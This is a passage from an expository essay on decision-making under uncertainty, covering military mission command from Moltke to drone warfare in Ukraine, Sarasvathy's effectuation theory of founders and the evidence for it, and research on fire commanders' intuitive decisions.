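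Commanders also need to trust their subordinates, who need to believe that an honest mistake won't end their careers. The German army treated passivity and indecision as worse than a wrong action. Spohn warned, in the last part of his article in The Tactical Notebook, that premature interference and repeated corrections make people hesitant. Lythgoe thinks many American commanders interfere because they dislike uncertainty. He cites research in which officers selected for the US Army War College scored below the general population on openness to experience, and those selected to command brigades scored lower still. Other studies link low openness with taking fewer risks. These findings lend some support to Lythgoe's explanation, but a personality test doesn't show how anyone commands in battle.

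Subordinates also have to trust their superiors. In Task & Purpose's *Don’t Believe All Those Stories About The Germans And Mission Command*, the historian Jonathan Boff describes how German officers became afraid to tell their superiors the truth towards the end of the First World War. With worse information, headquarters made worse decisions, which led to more failures and gave officers even more reason to hide what was going wrong.

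### Boyd's loop

John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who became a military theorist, described fighting as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, often called the OODA loop. Orienting means making sense of an observation using experience, training and expectations. Reyes was observing when she heard about the vehicles in the river, and she had oriented herself once she realised that the bridge no longer mattered much.

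A thermostat also observes, decides and acts, but Boyd's loop adds an opponent who is going through the same cycle. Each side's actions make the other side's picture out of date, so if one side is consistently faster, the other may keep responding to situations that no longer exist. In the common version, which Česūnas repeats, the side with the faster loop has the advantage and wins.

Something like this happened at Sedan in 1940. Lythgoe describes how Heinz Guderian's three tank divisions attacked across the Meuse on 13 May. French defenders stopped the two on the flanks, but the central division broke through. Its commander, Friedrich Kirchner, pressed on that night without orders, as Guderian's intent allowed. By morning he held a narrow strip of ground with little more than an infantry brigade and no tanks. The French had reorganised overnight and were ready to counterattack. When German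 scouts reported the French tanks, Guderian hurried back to the crossing and had his staff send a tank regiment over the river. Its tanks only just beat the French to a ridge near Bulson, and from there the Germans drove off the attack.

Speed mattered a great deal that morning, and the Germans were fast partly because they had prepared. Guderian's corps had rehearsed the river crossing before the campaign, and Kirchner's division had a written timetable that matched artillery fire to the troops' movements. The commanders had already worked out how to cross, so the tank group's chief of staff could leave the method to them. On the day of the crossing, according to Rosseels, he told them to get their divisions over the Meuse and added, "I don't care how you do it".

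A faster loop also helps less against some defences. Lythgoe notes that German initiative made little difference at Kursk in 1943 against Soviet troops who had prepared their positions well. Someone who misunderstands the situation and decides faster will only make the mistake sooner, as a Prussian general did in 1870.

### Spicheren

Moltke planned to cross the river Saar on a wide front on 9 August 1870 and pin the French army down while other German forces went round its flanks. Weapons and Warfare describes how Karl von Steinmetz, the elderly commander of the First Army, spoiled the timing because he wanted the glory of attacking first. He marched his men towards Saarbrücken, onto roads that Moltke had given to the Second Army.

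On the morning of 6 August, German cavalry found French soldiers on the heights near the village of Spicheren and took them for a rearguard covering a retreat. General Georg von Kameke, who led one of Steinmetz's divisions, believed the same and ordered an all-out attack. He was attacking an entire French corps in a strong position, with about 27,000 men and 90 guns, according to the encyclopedia article *Battle of Spicheren*.

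Kameke's division was soon in serious trouble. Other Prussian commanders heard the guns and marched towards them without waiting for orders, and their troops arrived in time to keep the attack going. French divisions within reach did not do the same. The French corps withdrew that evening, and the Germans had won, although they had lost more men.

The battle also upset Moltke's plan. He had wanted to keep the French on the Saar until he could attack them from several sides, but now they were falling back towards the fortress of Metz. *Battle of Spicheren* also records that Steinmetz's move south had cut off the Second Army's commander, Prince Friedrich Karl, from his forward cavalry. Friedrich Karl had once written warmly about the independence of Prussian officers.

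The three kinds of initiative were not equally justified. The commanders who marched to the guns had good information, since they could hear a battle, and they knew that Moltke would not want to lose a division. Kameke used his judgment but misunderstood the situation. Steinmetz knew the plan and broke it although nothing had happened to make it obsolete, which is inexcusable under any reasonable version of mission command.

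Moltke accepted the result and made a new plan. Lythgoe quotes his view that the demands of strategy "grow silent in the face of a tactical victory". Within weeks his armies had trapped a large French force in Metz. But he could adapt calmly because his subordinates had won. If the nearby French divisions had joined the battle early, Kameke might have lost his division before help arrived, and the subordinates' independence would have looked much less admirable.

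### Did it make the German army better?

Trevor Dupuy, an American officer and historian, made the best-known attempt to measure how well the Germans fought. In *A Genius for War* (1977) he estimated that, man for man, German ground troops in the Second World War inflicted casualties on the British and Americans at a rate about 50% higher than they suffered, whether attacking or defending. The historian John Sloan Brown objected that Dupuy's sample contained too many of Germany's better divisions. Dupuy's wider calculations also adjusted for terrain, weapons and defensive positions, and the size of those adjustments depended partly on his judgment.

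Even if the 50% is accurate, it reflects everything that made German troops effective, and mission command is only one possible cause. The sociologist Anthony King lists several others in Task & Purpose's *4 Myths Of Mission Command Everyone Should Reconsider*. Germany was a major industrial power with a large, well-armed army. Many of its soldiers were fanatical nationalists, and the army executed an estimated 15,000 of its own men to keep discipline. Mistakes by Germany's enemies also matter. One review, summarised in a Royal Australian Air Force reading guide, criticises an enthusiastic book for barely mentioning how rigid French doctrine contributed to the defeat of 1940.

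Showing that mission command wins battles would require comparing units that gave orders differently but were alike in training, equipment and everything else. Wars don't provide such units. The nearest substitute is to check whether German officers really used mission command, and the results weaken the case for it.

Boff finds little mission command among senior German commanders in the First World War. In 1914 the high command swung between chaos and tight control. Erich von Falkenhayn, who took over that autumn, felt insecure in his post and controlled his generals closely. Paul von Hindenburg and Erich Ludendorff replaced him in August 1916. They delegated at first, and the prince commanding on the Somme later said he had a free hand, but this lasted only a few months. Ludendorff eventually told front-line divisions where to place individual anti-tank batteries. Boff allows that mission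 command may have worked for platoon and company commanders, who led the smallest units. Above that level, he thinks the army harmed itself by claiming a freedom its officers did not have, because they never knew where their authority ended.

The evidence from the Second World War is nearly the reverse. Marco Sigg, whose research Stahel summarises, studied three German divisions and found little independent action at the lower levels. Radios had improved, and commanders led from close to the front, so they could direct their subordinates almost continuously. In 1944 a German training officer described the balance as 95% following orders and 5% departing from them. King cites Erwin Rommel, whom many treat as a model of mission command. In France in 1940, Rommel ignored his superior's intentions but took over from his own regimental commanders whenever there was a crisis.

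The divisions Sigg studied were mostly defending on the eastern front in 1942–43, and attacking troops may have needed more freedom. Departures from orders can also matter even when they are rare, because they tend to come when a plan has failed. Still, if lower-level initiative was so uncommon, it is hard to argue that it was the main reason for German effectiveness.

Senior German generals acted with a lot of independence, and some abused it by pursuing the operations they preferred and claiming that their orders were to destroy the enemy. Sigg blames ambition, rivalry and a habit of overestimating what an attack could achieve. A commander's intent has to rule some actions out, because one as broad as "destroy the enemy" can excuse almost anything.

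The method may also have increased officer losses, because officers who are expected to judge the situation in person have to be near the fighting. Five weeks into the invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941, the 20th Panzer Division reported that its infantry brigades had lost half their officers. Stahel and Sigg see this as part of a wider German taste for risk and for leading from the front, so delegation only partly explains the losses. But an army that depends on well-trained junior leaders will suffer especially badly when it loses them faster than it can train new ones.

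Germany's defeats in both world wars do not prove that its command method was bad, because its enemies had more people and industry, and skill in battle could not make up for poor strategic decisions. The defeats do show that winning engagements isn't enough to win a war. According to King, the Allies gave their divisions less freedom than the Germans did, and were often less successful in individual engagements as a result. But they concentrated artillery and other resources under army commanders and gave those commanders a lot of freedom, which King argues was mission command at a higher level. This arrangement helped the Allies in the long campaigns where massed force decided the outcome.

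### How much freedom is too much?

Israel offers a better comparison than most, because the same army tried two versions of the method against Egypt within eleven years. In the 1956 Suez campaign, Lythgoe writes, Israeli brigades fought almost independently, with little more than a mission and the commander's intent. The brigades had mixed success and failed to support one another, and Israeli soldiers often fired on their own side. The army won, but its commanders decided that they had given the brigades too much independence. The results were far better in the Six-Day War of 1967, when division commanders made sure that their brigades supported one another and the commanders above them coordinated the divisions.

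Tighter coordination was one change, but Israel also began the 1967 war by destroying most of Egypt's air force on the ground, which would have helped the Israeli army under almost any system of command. The comparison therefore suggests that coordination helps but can't show how much.

A comparison within the 1967 campaign may be more instructive. General Israel Tal's division drove along the Mediterranean coast with faulty intelligence and had to improvise so often that the battle barely resembled his plan. General Ariel Sharon's division attacked a fortified Egyptian position at Umm-Qatef in a tightly controlled operation. Both succeeded. Sharon could plan in detail because his target was fixed, and he needed tight control because his units had to strike together, while Tal had to respond to events he had not expected.

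Lythgoe uses such cases to argue against officers who want the US Army to decentralise as much as possible. He says even a good statement of intent loses its value during a battle, because it is based on a prediction. As events depart from that prediction, subordinates who all want to follow the same intent begin to interpret it differently. Each may do something sensible for his own unit and still leave a neighbour exposed. Lythgoe wants commanders to repeat a cycle in which they coordinate as much as the next action requires, explain their intent, let subordinates use their initiative, and collect their reports. An air assault, for example, needs a lot of control, which the commander can loosen once the troops have landed.

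This seems right, though it leaves the hardest decision to the commander's judgment. Hill and Niemi (2017), in *The Trouble with Mission Command*, make a similar complaint about the official American doctrine. They argue that it starts with a preference for decentralising but does not give officers the tools to work out where control should lie. An army whose doctrine favours decentralising too strongly can still have commanders who control too much in practice. The Strategy Bridge's *U.S. Army Mission Command at a Crossroads* (2019) praises the US Army's new manual but criticises it for failing to confront an increasingly detailed style of command in the army. Lythgoe agrees that American commanders often control too much.

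In *Mission Command 2.0* (2017), King doubts that today's armies practise the same kind of mission command as Moltke's did. In the twentieth century, a commander who lost contact with headquarters could often do as he thought best, because his decision affected mainly his own troops. Now even a fairly junior commander may have to coordinate ground troops, aircraft and ships, and a sudden change of direction can disrupt all of them. King uses the American generals Stanley McChrystal and James Mattis to show how closely commanders at different levels now depend on one another. Their staffs rehearse decisions that may come up, so that when somebody takes the initiative, the others already know roughly what it will involve.

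Much of this is planning for improvisation, which is not entirely new, since Guderian's officers also rehearsed. *Collective Command* (Klitmøller and Obling, 2021) questions King's claim that command has changed radically from an individual practice into a collective one. But whether command has changed in kind or only in degree, Reyes's situation becomes harder as more units depend on her. If aircraft are due to attack near the road junction at 14:00, she needs to know before she moves her company there.

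### Drones and live video in Ukraine

The first weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 don't clearly show that mission command wins battles, though many people took them as a victory for it. Small Ukrainian teams ambushed long Russian columns near Kyiv, often with little direction from above, while the Russians seemed slow to change a plan that had plainly failed. NATO countries had been training Ukrainian troops since 2014, partly to replace the centralised habits of the Soviet army. But the Ukrainians also had good anti-tank weapons and were defending places they knew. The Russian plan had assumed weak resistance and would have gone badly under most systems of command.

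Both armies in the war now use small drones in great numbers, and many of the drones send live video to headquarters. A senior officer many kilometres away can watch a single squad cross a field. He no longer has to wait for a report, which removes one of the main reasons for letting the squad's leader decide. Some Ukrainian officers have complained publicly that their superiors manage small units in too much detail, and live video makes that easier.

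German officers had almost the same debate about radio between the world wars. Some argued that better communications would reduce the need for independence, and the later experience of the divisions Sigg studied supports them to some extent. But Lythgoe says that American attempts to give senior commanders a complete picture mostly failed and sometimes made things worse, because junior commanders had to spend their time supplying headquarters with information.

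Drones can also let lower-level units make more of the decisions. A company or battalion with its own drone team can find a target and attack it within minutes, without asking a higher headquarters to send aircraft or artillery. Someone watching the video may see an enemy that the squad can't, and then has good reason to warn it. But the video doesn't show how exhausted the soldiers are, how much ammunition they have left, or whether the ground will hold a vehicle. Even when it is accurate, it can leave out what the people on the spot can feel, as the heart trace that Skylab's doctors watched could.

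Česūnas says that running Boyd's loop faster is helping in Ukraine, but he offers no data from the war. The complaints about micromanagement are also anecdotal, and officers whose operations have failed have a reason to blame their superiors. A fair test would compare similar units under close and loose control, including during the hours when electronic jamming cuts off the video. A squad leader who has followed radio orders for months may then have to make the first important decision alone, with very little practice.

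## How do founders act when the market cannot be predicted?

Captain Reyes could give up her task at the bridge, but her commander had fixed her purpose. A founder often has nobody to fix the purpose. A new product has no past sales from which to estimate demand, and people who have never seen anything like it can't reliably say whether they would buy it. Nobody can calculate the odds, so the founder faces uncertainty in Knight's sense. Effectuation is an account of how experienced founders act in that position. It goes beyond replanning because the founder may replace the goal as well as the remaining steps.

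### Starting from the goal or from the means

In *Causation and Effectuation*, the business scholar Saras Sarasvathy (2001) contrasted causal reasoning, in which people start with a goal and look for the best means of reaching it, with effectual reasoning, in which they start with the means they already have and consider what they could create with them.

*Effectual versus predictive logics in entrepreneurial decision-making* (Dew, Read and colleagues, 2009) compares a chef who follows a recipe with one who looks at the ingredients in the kitchen and imagines meals to make from them. The second chef improvises with the materials at hand, but effectuation also involves other people, as in the paper's example of a fashion designer. A causal designer predicts next season's taste from market research, designs clothes to match and then looks for distributors. An effectual designer first signs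 contracts with large distributors and then designs the clothes they have agreed on.

The second designer needs a less accurate forecast, because the distributors who will sell the clothes helped choose them. Sarasvathy calls this a logic of control, as opposed to a logic of prediction. The control is partial, since the distributors may still misjudge what shoppers want.

| | Causal reasoning | Effectual reasoning |
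|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A chosen goal | The means at hand |
| How much to risk | What the expected return justifies | What the founder can bear to lose |
| Other people | Study competitors, then recruit whoever the goal requires | Work with those who commit themselves, and let them influence the goal |
| Surprises | Avoid them | Make use of them |
| The future | Predict it | Shape it |

Most founders mix effectual and causal reasoning. Sarasvathy expected effectual reasoning to matter most at the start, when uncertainty is greatest, and to give way to causal reasoning as the firm and its market become more predictable (Perry, Chandler and Markova, 2012, *Entrepreneurial Effectuation*).

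### From one commitment to the next

Sarasvathy's account has five principles, and an invented example shows how they fit together. Ana, a cook at a primary school, wants to work for herself. She begins with who she is, what she knows and whom she knows, which Sarasvathy calls the "bird in the hand" principle. She is good at cooking for children with food allergies, and she knows their parents, the headteacher and a wholesaler. She could sell packed lunches, teach classes or advise other schools, and she doesn't have to choose one yet.

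Next she decides what she can afford to lose. She sets aside €5,000 and her evenings for six months, without forecasting what the project will earn. A founder's affordable loss can also include reputation, friendships and health, which are harder to put a limit on than money.

Then she talks to people and works with those who commit something. The headteacher lets her use the school kitchen in the evenings, and twelve parents pay for a month of packed lunches in advance. Sarasvathy calls this the "crazy quilt" principle, because the founder stitches the venture together from whatever each partner brings. A commitment is much better evidence than a friendly answer to a survey, because the other person has to give something up to make it.

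Two months later a supermarket starts selling similar lunches at half her price. One of the parents, a hospital dietitian, mentions that patients with severe allergies often go home to an empty fridge, and Ana starts making frozen meals for them. Making use of a setback is the "lemonade" principle. The last principle, the "pilot in the plane", covers the whole approach. Ana relies more on what she and her partners can do than on market forecasts.

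These steps form a cycle. Each commitment brings new means, such as the hospital's freezer van, and the new means suggest new goals. Commitments also bring constraints. The hospital insists on a nut-free kitchen, which rules out some of Ana's other plans, and it expects a say in the menu. As constraints build up, fewer goals remain open, until Ana has a recognisable product and regular customers. If nobody commits, the cycle stops early, and she loses at most €5,000.

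Ana kept a broad aim, to earn a living by cooking for people with allergies, and other people's commitments made it more specific. She did not plan to supply a hospital, but she did not act at random either. In a reply to critics, *Response to Arend, Sarooghi, and Burkemper (2015)*, Read, Sarasvathy and colleagues (2016) deny that effectuation is a theory of trial and error, and describe high-level goals that take shape through partners' commitments.

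### Three small trials or one launch

Suppose a founder can afford to lose €15,000. She can spend it all on one launch with a 20% chance of success, or on three trials at €5,000 each. If each trial also has a 20% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that all three fail is 0.8³, or about 51%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 49%.

If she runs the trials one after another and stops at the first success, she will also spend less, about €12,200 on average. She may learn from her failures, and if that raises her chance of success to 30% on the second trial and 40% on the third, her overall chance rises to 66%.

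Most of the apparent advantage of small trials comes from assuming that a third of the money buys the same 20% chance of success. A trial can be too small to work. If cutting the budget reduces each trial's chance to 7%, the three together have slightly less than a 20% chance of producing at least one success, and the single launch is the better bet.

The trials may also fail together. Suppose all three can succeed only if parents are willing to pay extra for safe food. There is a 50% chance that they are, and if so, each trial has a 40% chance of success. Each trial still succeeds 20% of the time overall, but the chance of at least one success falls to 39%. If the trials are so alike that they always succeed or fail together, that chance is only 20%.

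The size of the success also matters. If a successful trial is worth only a third as much as a successful launch, running all three trials makes the founder less likely to end up with nothing, but her average payoff is the same as from the launch.

Small trials lose this advantage when they can't reveal demand. An online marketplace, for example, attracts sellers only if it has many buyers, and buyers only if it has many sellers. A €5,000 version would attract too few of either, so it would fail even if a large version would have worked. Three such trials have no chance of success, while the launch still has a 20% chance.

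A trial can also be misleading. Suppose the founder uses the trials to choose one of three ideas, each with a 20% chance of success, and will launch it later with new money. If only her friends buy, out of kindness, she learns nothing about real customers. Her choice is no better than a random one, so the launch still has a 20% chance, and she has already spent €15,000.

Affordable loss is a good rule for surviving mistakes, but it doesn't identify good projects. A founder who follows it strictly could waste years on cheap, hopeless ideas or turn down an excellent one because it is expensive. Someone who gave an AI agent a shop to run might well set it a loss limit for the same reason, but would still need another way to make it choose well.

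### What the expert founders said

Sarasvathy drew her principles from recordings of successful founders solving problems aloud. In the 1990s she took names from a list of the 100 most successful American entrepreneurs and from the winners of a national award, and kept those whose companies had gone public. She invited 245 founders, and 45 agreed. She recorded 30 of them and could use 27 of the recordings. The founders in those 27 had each started at least three companies, and seven on average.

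Each founder read about an imaginary product called Venturing, a game about running a company, and worked through ten decisions about how to turn it into a business. They had to think aloud throughout, because people who explain a decision afterwards tend to turn it into a good story. Sarasvathy soon noticed that they distrusted surveys, focus groups and other attempts to predict demand. One founder said he would try to sell the product before making it: "So my market research would actually be hands on actual selling." According to Sarasvathy and her co-authors, 63% of the founders used effectual reasoning more than three-quarters of the time.

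Dew, Sarasvathy and colleagues gave some of the same problems to 37 business students, most of whom had never founded a company. Someone who did not know what the researchers expected also coded all the transcripts, and the results agreed well with the researchers' own.

| | 27 expert founders | 37 business students |
|---|---|---|
| People who said they disbelieved the market research | 15 | 2 |
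| People who suggested customers not listed in the exercise | 12 | 2 |
| People who raised costs or available money | 24 | 16 |
| Mentions of possible partnerships | 21 | 5 |
| Comments on the venture as a whole | 123 | 5 |

The founders also talked more than the students, which would have raised their number of comments on almost any subject, but not enough to explain a difference of 123 to 5. This matters less for the rows that count people rather than comments. Both groups rarely appealed to gut feeling, the founders nine times and the students six, so the founders were not simply trusting their instincts more.

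The study gives good evidence that the founders and students reasoned differently, but it is less clear why. The founders were 27 years older on average, and the students were taking courses that taught them to use market research. Dew and colleagues suspect that the courses explain much of the contrast. If so, the students' reasoning reflects what business schools teach, and an untrained beginner might reason quite differently. *Microfoundations for New Market Creation* (Dew, Read and colleagues, 2018) later compared expert founders with expert managers and again reported differences, so inexperience in business can't be the whole explanation.

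The study also can't show that effectual reasoning makes founders successful. Every expert had taken a company public, so the study left out any founders who reasoned the same way but went bankrupt. The experts may have reasoned this way because they were already successful, since a famous founder can find partners easily and a rich one can afford to lose more. The exercise contained no unexpected events, so it did not test the lemonade principle, the one closest to adapting when a plan fails.

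### Does effectuation lead to better results?

To find out whether a way of reasoning works, researchers have to compare the results of people who use it with those of people who don't. For a decade, few made that comparison. Perry and colleagues found 29 articles mainly about effectuation, and only 13 of them contained data.

One of these, *A meta-analytic review of effectuation and venture performance* (Read, Song and Smit, 2009), was a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier studies. It used articles from a single journal, covering 9,897 new ventures in total, and linked three of the principles to better performance. *Get It Together!*, by Smolka, Verheul and colleagues, lists the three as starting from one's means, forming partnerships and making use of surprises. Affordable loss had no significant link with performance.

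The meta-analysis covers many ventures, but the original researchers were not studying effectuation, so Read and colleagues had to use proxies, measurements of something else that they took as signs of effectual reasoning. For partnerships, these included a firm's number of alliances and the outsiders on its board. But a firm may form alliances after carefully analyzing its competitors, which would be causal reasoning, or it may find partners easily because it is already doing well. The meta-analysis therefore shows that successful young firms tend to have certain features, but it is much weaker evidence of how their founders made decisions.

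*The effectiveness of effectuation* (Chen, Liu and Chen, 2021), a later meta-analysis, also found a positive effect overall, with stronger effects in high-technology industries, emerging countries and older firms. The first two results fit the theory, since markets there are probably harder to predict. The result for older firms fits less well, because Sarasvathy expected effectual reasoning to help most at the beginning. Older firms may benefit more because they have more means to start from. They are also the firms that survived, which could make any habit they share look useful.

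Research on founders is more favorable to business plans than the theory might suggest. *Should Entrepreneurs Plan or Just Storm the Castle?* (Brinckmann, Grichnik and Kapsa, 2010) is a meta-analysis of planning in small firms. According to Smolka and colleagues' summary, both written plans and the process of planning were associated with better performance in new ventures, though the strength of the association depended on the firm's age and the surrounding culture. A plan can help a founder notice missing steps, and it can also persuade a bank or an investor to take the firm seriously. Brinckmann and colleagues recommend that founders plan and act at the same time, revising the plan as they learn.

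Smolka and colleagues tested this combination by surveying 1,453 students in 25 countries who were running their own companies. The founders were 31 years old on average, and about half had no employees. They rated how much they had used each kind of reasoning, and how their sales, market share and profit compared with their competitors'.

Both kinds of reasoning were associated with better performance, but the association was about twice as strong for causal reasoning, with a regression coefficient of 0.23 against 0.12 for effectual reasoning. Founders who used a lot of both did better than the two separate effects would predict, and most of this benefit came from combining planning with experiments. Smolka and colleagues also grouped the founders by the reasoning they relied on. Those who relied mainly on effectual reasoning did worse than those who used both about equally, while those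 who relied mainly on causal reasoning did about as well as the balanced group.

These results don't prove that planning causes success, because founders answered all the survey questions at one time, and a founder whose company is thriving may remember having planned it carefully. Founders also judged their own performance, and the survey didn't include companies that had already closed. Still, the results don't support the idea that founders should stop planning.

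Two effectual principles, getting early commitments from customers and suppliers and staying flexible, were associated with better performance. Experimenting on its own made no clear difference, and founders who paid more attention to affordable loss reported slightly worse performance. Smolka and colleagues suggest that this last principle helps founders avoid losses but doesn't make a company grow.

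This fits Sarasvathy's original claim. She proposed that effectuation would make failure cheaper and quicker, but did not expect it to make failure less likely. In the three-trial example, 20% of the small ventures succeed, the same share as for large launches. A researcher who compares companies would therefore see no benefit, even though the founder's chance of at least one success has risen from 20% to 49%. A fair test would have to follow founders through several ventures, including the failed ones, and count their losses as well as their earnings.

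### The critics and their answer

*Effectuation as Ineffectual?* (Arend, Sarooghi and Burkemper, 2015) is the best-known attack on effectuation theory. Its authors argued that the theory describes what founders do without explaining it, neglects earlier research and does not specify clearly when it applies. They also found too little evidence for the theory.

In their reply, Sarasvathy and her co-authors accused the critics of reviewing only a small part of the literature. They identified 85 relevant works beyond the 26 the critics had cited. But half of the 28 additional empirical studies they describe had fewer than ten cases, and many of those were detailed histories of a few firms. Such histories can show how effectuation works in practice, but not whether other founders would have done better or worse without it.

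Their other answer was that the critics had treated effectuation as a law about a fixed world, when people partly make the world they act in. They thought it better to ask where, when and for whom effectuation is useful than whether it is true. This is a reasonable way to judge a method, but effectuation can still be tested. If founders can learn it, researchers can teach it to some of them and compare their results with those of other founders. Effectuation's defenders also conceded that researchers still needed to work out when founders should use other approaches, and how to combine prediction with control. Arend and his co-authors were right that the theory had left this open, and it is probably what a founder most needs to know.

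In *Contesting Effectuation Theory*, Kitching and Rouse make the more basic objection that a way of making decisions can't explain how companies come into existence, because it leaves out most of the conditions that make a company possible. Founders need laws that protect property and contracts, customers who regard the business as legitimate, and access to money. Their class, gender and ethnicity affect how much of this they can get. Effectuation theory starts with what founders have but doesn't explain why some have so much more than others, so it gives founders too much credit for the result.

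The arithmetic of small trials supports part of this objection. A founder who can lose €15,000 gets three attempts and a 49% chance of at least one success, while an equally able founder who can lose only €5,000 gets one attempt and a 20% chance. They reason in the same way, so the difference comes entirely from their savings. Contacts probably matter in a similar way. Ana met the dietitian because she worked at the right school, and a cook who knew fewer professionals might never have heard about the hospital's patients.

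Sarasvathy's sample was also narrow. All 27 founders were men, 90% were American, and two-thirds had graduate degrees. She pointed out that women made up less than 0.5% of the founders who met her criteria, so the sample reflected the group she had set out to study. But something other than reasoning must have kept so many women out of that group, which is close to Kitching and Rouse's point.

Their objection is weaker as a criticism of the advice, because a founder can choose how much to risk and whom to ask for help, even though she can't choose her parents or change contract law. Effectuation may therefore be useful to founders even if it is a poor explanation of why some people become founders.

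### Teaching founders to test a theory

*A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (Camuffo, Cordova and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial with 116 Italian start-ups. It tested training in a method that has something in common with both planning and effectuation. The researchers assigned the training at random, so they did not have to worry that more talented or wealthier founders had chosen one method over another.

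Founders in both groups attended ten training sessions and learned how to get feedback from the market. One group also learned to work like scientists. These founders had to state a theory of why their idea would succeed, derive hypotheses from it and test them rigorously. The others followed their own intuitions about how to judge an idea. The researchers then collected data on the companies 16 times over about a year.

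The founders with scientific training were more likely to switch to a different idea, but not more likely to give up altogether in the early stages. Their companies also performed better. The psychologist Adam Grant, who describes the trial in his book *Think Again* (2021), reports that average revenue over the following year was more than $12,000 in the scientific group and less than $300 in the other. A few companies with good sales could account for most of that difference, because each group had fewer than 60 companies and the second group sold almost nothing.

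In 2024, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues combined the original trial with three others, for a total of 759 firms. With more data, it became clear that founders given the scientific training were more likely to abandon their idea. They were also more likely to make a few major changes, and less likely to make none or to keep changing.

Giving up early can be a benefit of training, because an entrepreneur who spends three years on a hopeless product loses savings and the chance to do something else. The researchers think the method makes founders search more efficiently and doubt their own theories more. The main findings of the larger study concern decisions about whether to give up, which the trials could observe within months. It takes longer to establish whether those decisions were right, because nobody can see how an abandoned idea would have done.

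A theory can help a founder work out why a product isn't selling. Suppose Ana puts her packed lunches on sale and few parents buy them. The price may be too high, the food may be dull, or parents may not believe that a school kitchen can keep out traces of nuts. Without a theory, she has to guess, and she may cut the price when the real problem is trust. But suppose she had written down beforehand that parents would pay more because they distrust factory labels, and that a visit to the kitchen would therefore raise sales. She can then invite half the parents to visit and compare the two groups' orders. If the visit makes no difference, she knows which belief to reconsider, just as she would with a plan that lists its assumptions.

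The trials did not refute effectuation, because the founders in the comparison group used whatever methods came naturally to them and had not been taught Sarasvathy's principles. The scientific method is also compatible with effectuation, since a founder can start with her means, limit her losses and still write down what she expects each test to show. The experts who preferred selling to market research were also running tests of a kind. The founder who wanted to sell before production hoped to learn what the obstacles were and which prices worked better.

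After seven companies, such a founder probably has many theories about customers that he no longer needs to spell out. A beginner who copies his improvising without his experience will get the same feedback but may not know how to interpret it. If she changes her idea after every bad week, she may only make her results more erratic, like the archer who adjusts her aim after every miss.

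## What do people draw on when they improvise well?

Experience seems to help founders interpret feedback, but a company can take years to succeed or fail, so it is hard to see what that experience consists of. Psychologists have learned more from fire commanders, the officers who decide where crews and hoses go at a fire. Commanders often have less than a minute to make a decision, and they usually find out the same day whether it was a good one.

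### How fire commanders decide

Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, reported on interviews with 26 commanders who had an average of 23 years' experience. Each commander described a difficult incident from beginning to end. The interviewers then went back through it in order, looking for decision points, moments when the commander could have done something else. They found 156 in 32 incidents.

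The researchers had expected that commanders short of time would compare two options instead of many. The commanders insisted that they had rarely compared anything and did not feel they were making decisions at all. In 127 of the 156 cases (81%), they recognised a familiar kind of situation and knew at once what to do. They compared options in 18 cases (12%). In the other 11, they faced something unfamiliar and had to invent an option.

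Klein and his colleagues built the recognition-primed decision model from these answers. When a commander recognises a situation, he recalls a usual response and expects certain things to happen next. If the situation fits the familiar pattern, he acts. If something is unusual, he first imagines carrying out the response and looks for anything that would go wrong. When he finds a flaw, he fixes it if he can, and otherwise considers the next response that occurs to him. He takes the first one that seems to work, without ranking the alternatives. This suits emergencies because he nearly always has something he could do immediately, which he would not have halfway through a careful comparison.

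One commander went through this process at a highway overpass, where a semi-conscious woman was hanging from the metal supports of a sign while two firefighters held her arms and legs. He first considered the standard rescue harness, but it fastens at the front and she was face down. Turning her over would endanger her and his crew, and fastening the harness from behind would strain her back. A rescue strap had the same problem, and he couldn't think of another way to use it that was simple enough to explain. Then he remembered the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to a ladder, which has a single buckle and goes on easily from behind. He had considered four options, one at a time, in less than a minute.

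People who test a plan by imagining it can check only what they think to imagine. The commander had pictured how the belt would fasten but not how it would fit. Firefighters wear the belt over thick coats, and the woman was so slender that she slipped through it. Luckily, a crew on a ladder below caught her. He realised afterwards that a plain rope would have been better, but firefighters no longer thought of ropes as rescue equipment.

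The study relied on the commanders' memories, and the interviewers often had to suggest the options that a commander had supposedly passed over. The researchers did not formally check whether different people would classify the decisions the same way. They also studied how commanders decided, not how well. Klein and colleagues therefore offered the model as a hypothesis. But they had asked for difficult incidents, which should have involved more comparison of options than routine ones.

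One fire in the study was so unusual that recognition mostly failed. In midwinter, a tank ruptured at a rural oil and gas pumping station, and the burning oil made a wall of flame more than 15 metres high. Fire companies came from six small towns. They had no water at the site and very little foam, and none had fought anything like it.

| | Pumping station | All other incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 22 | 134 |
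| Recognised a familiar situation | 10 (45%) | 117 (87%) |
| Compared options | 8 (36%) | 10 (7%) |
| Invented an option | 4 (18%) | 7 (5%) |

Experienced officers were now deliberating like beginners. After two days of getting nowhere, they spent the third day planning instead. They finally brought in consultants who had fought such fires before and immediately saw what to do. The fire took a week to contain.

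### When does an intuition deserve trust?

Klein's admiration for experts seemed to put him at odds with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgments are often wrong. The two worked together for several years to find out where they disagreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they report that they agreed on most things that mattered, including two conditions for trusting an intuition.

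The first condition is a regular environment, in which what a person can observe reliably indicates what will happen. A burning building probably gives some warning before it collapses. Public information gives no such warning of a change in a share price, because traders would already have acted on it. The second condition is a chance to learn those regularities through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

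Some nurses who care for sick newborns meet both conditions. They could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and worked out which signs they were using, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. An early twentieth-century doctor often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid, and he checked by feeling their tongues. He was usually right, because he did not wash his hands between patients and was infecting them himself. Being right so often must have made him confident in his intuition. Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, since people can't tell from the feeling alone whether an intuition comes from skill.

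### How can anyone have an intuition about something new?

By these standards, nobody should be able to improvise well in a new situation, because signs that used to be reliable may now mislead and nobody has had a chance to practise. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper whose structural heat shielding has been unexpectedly damaged.

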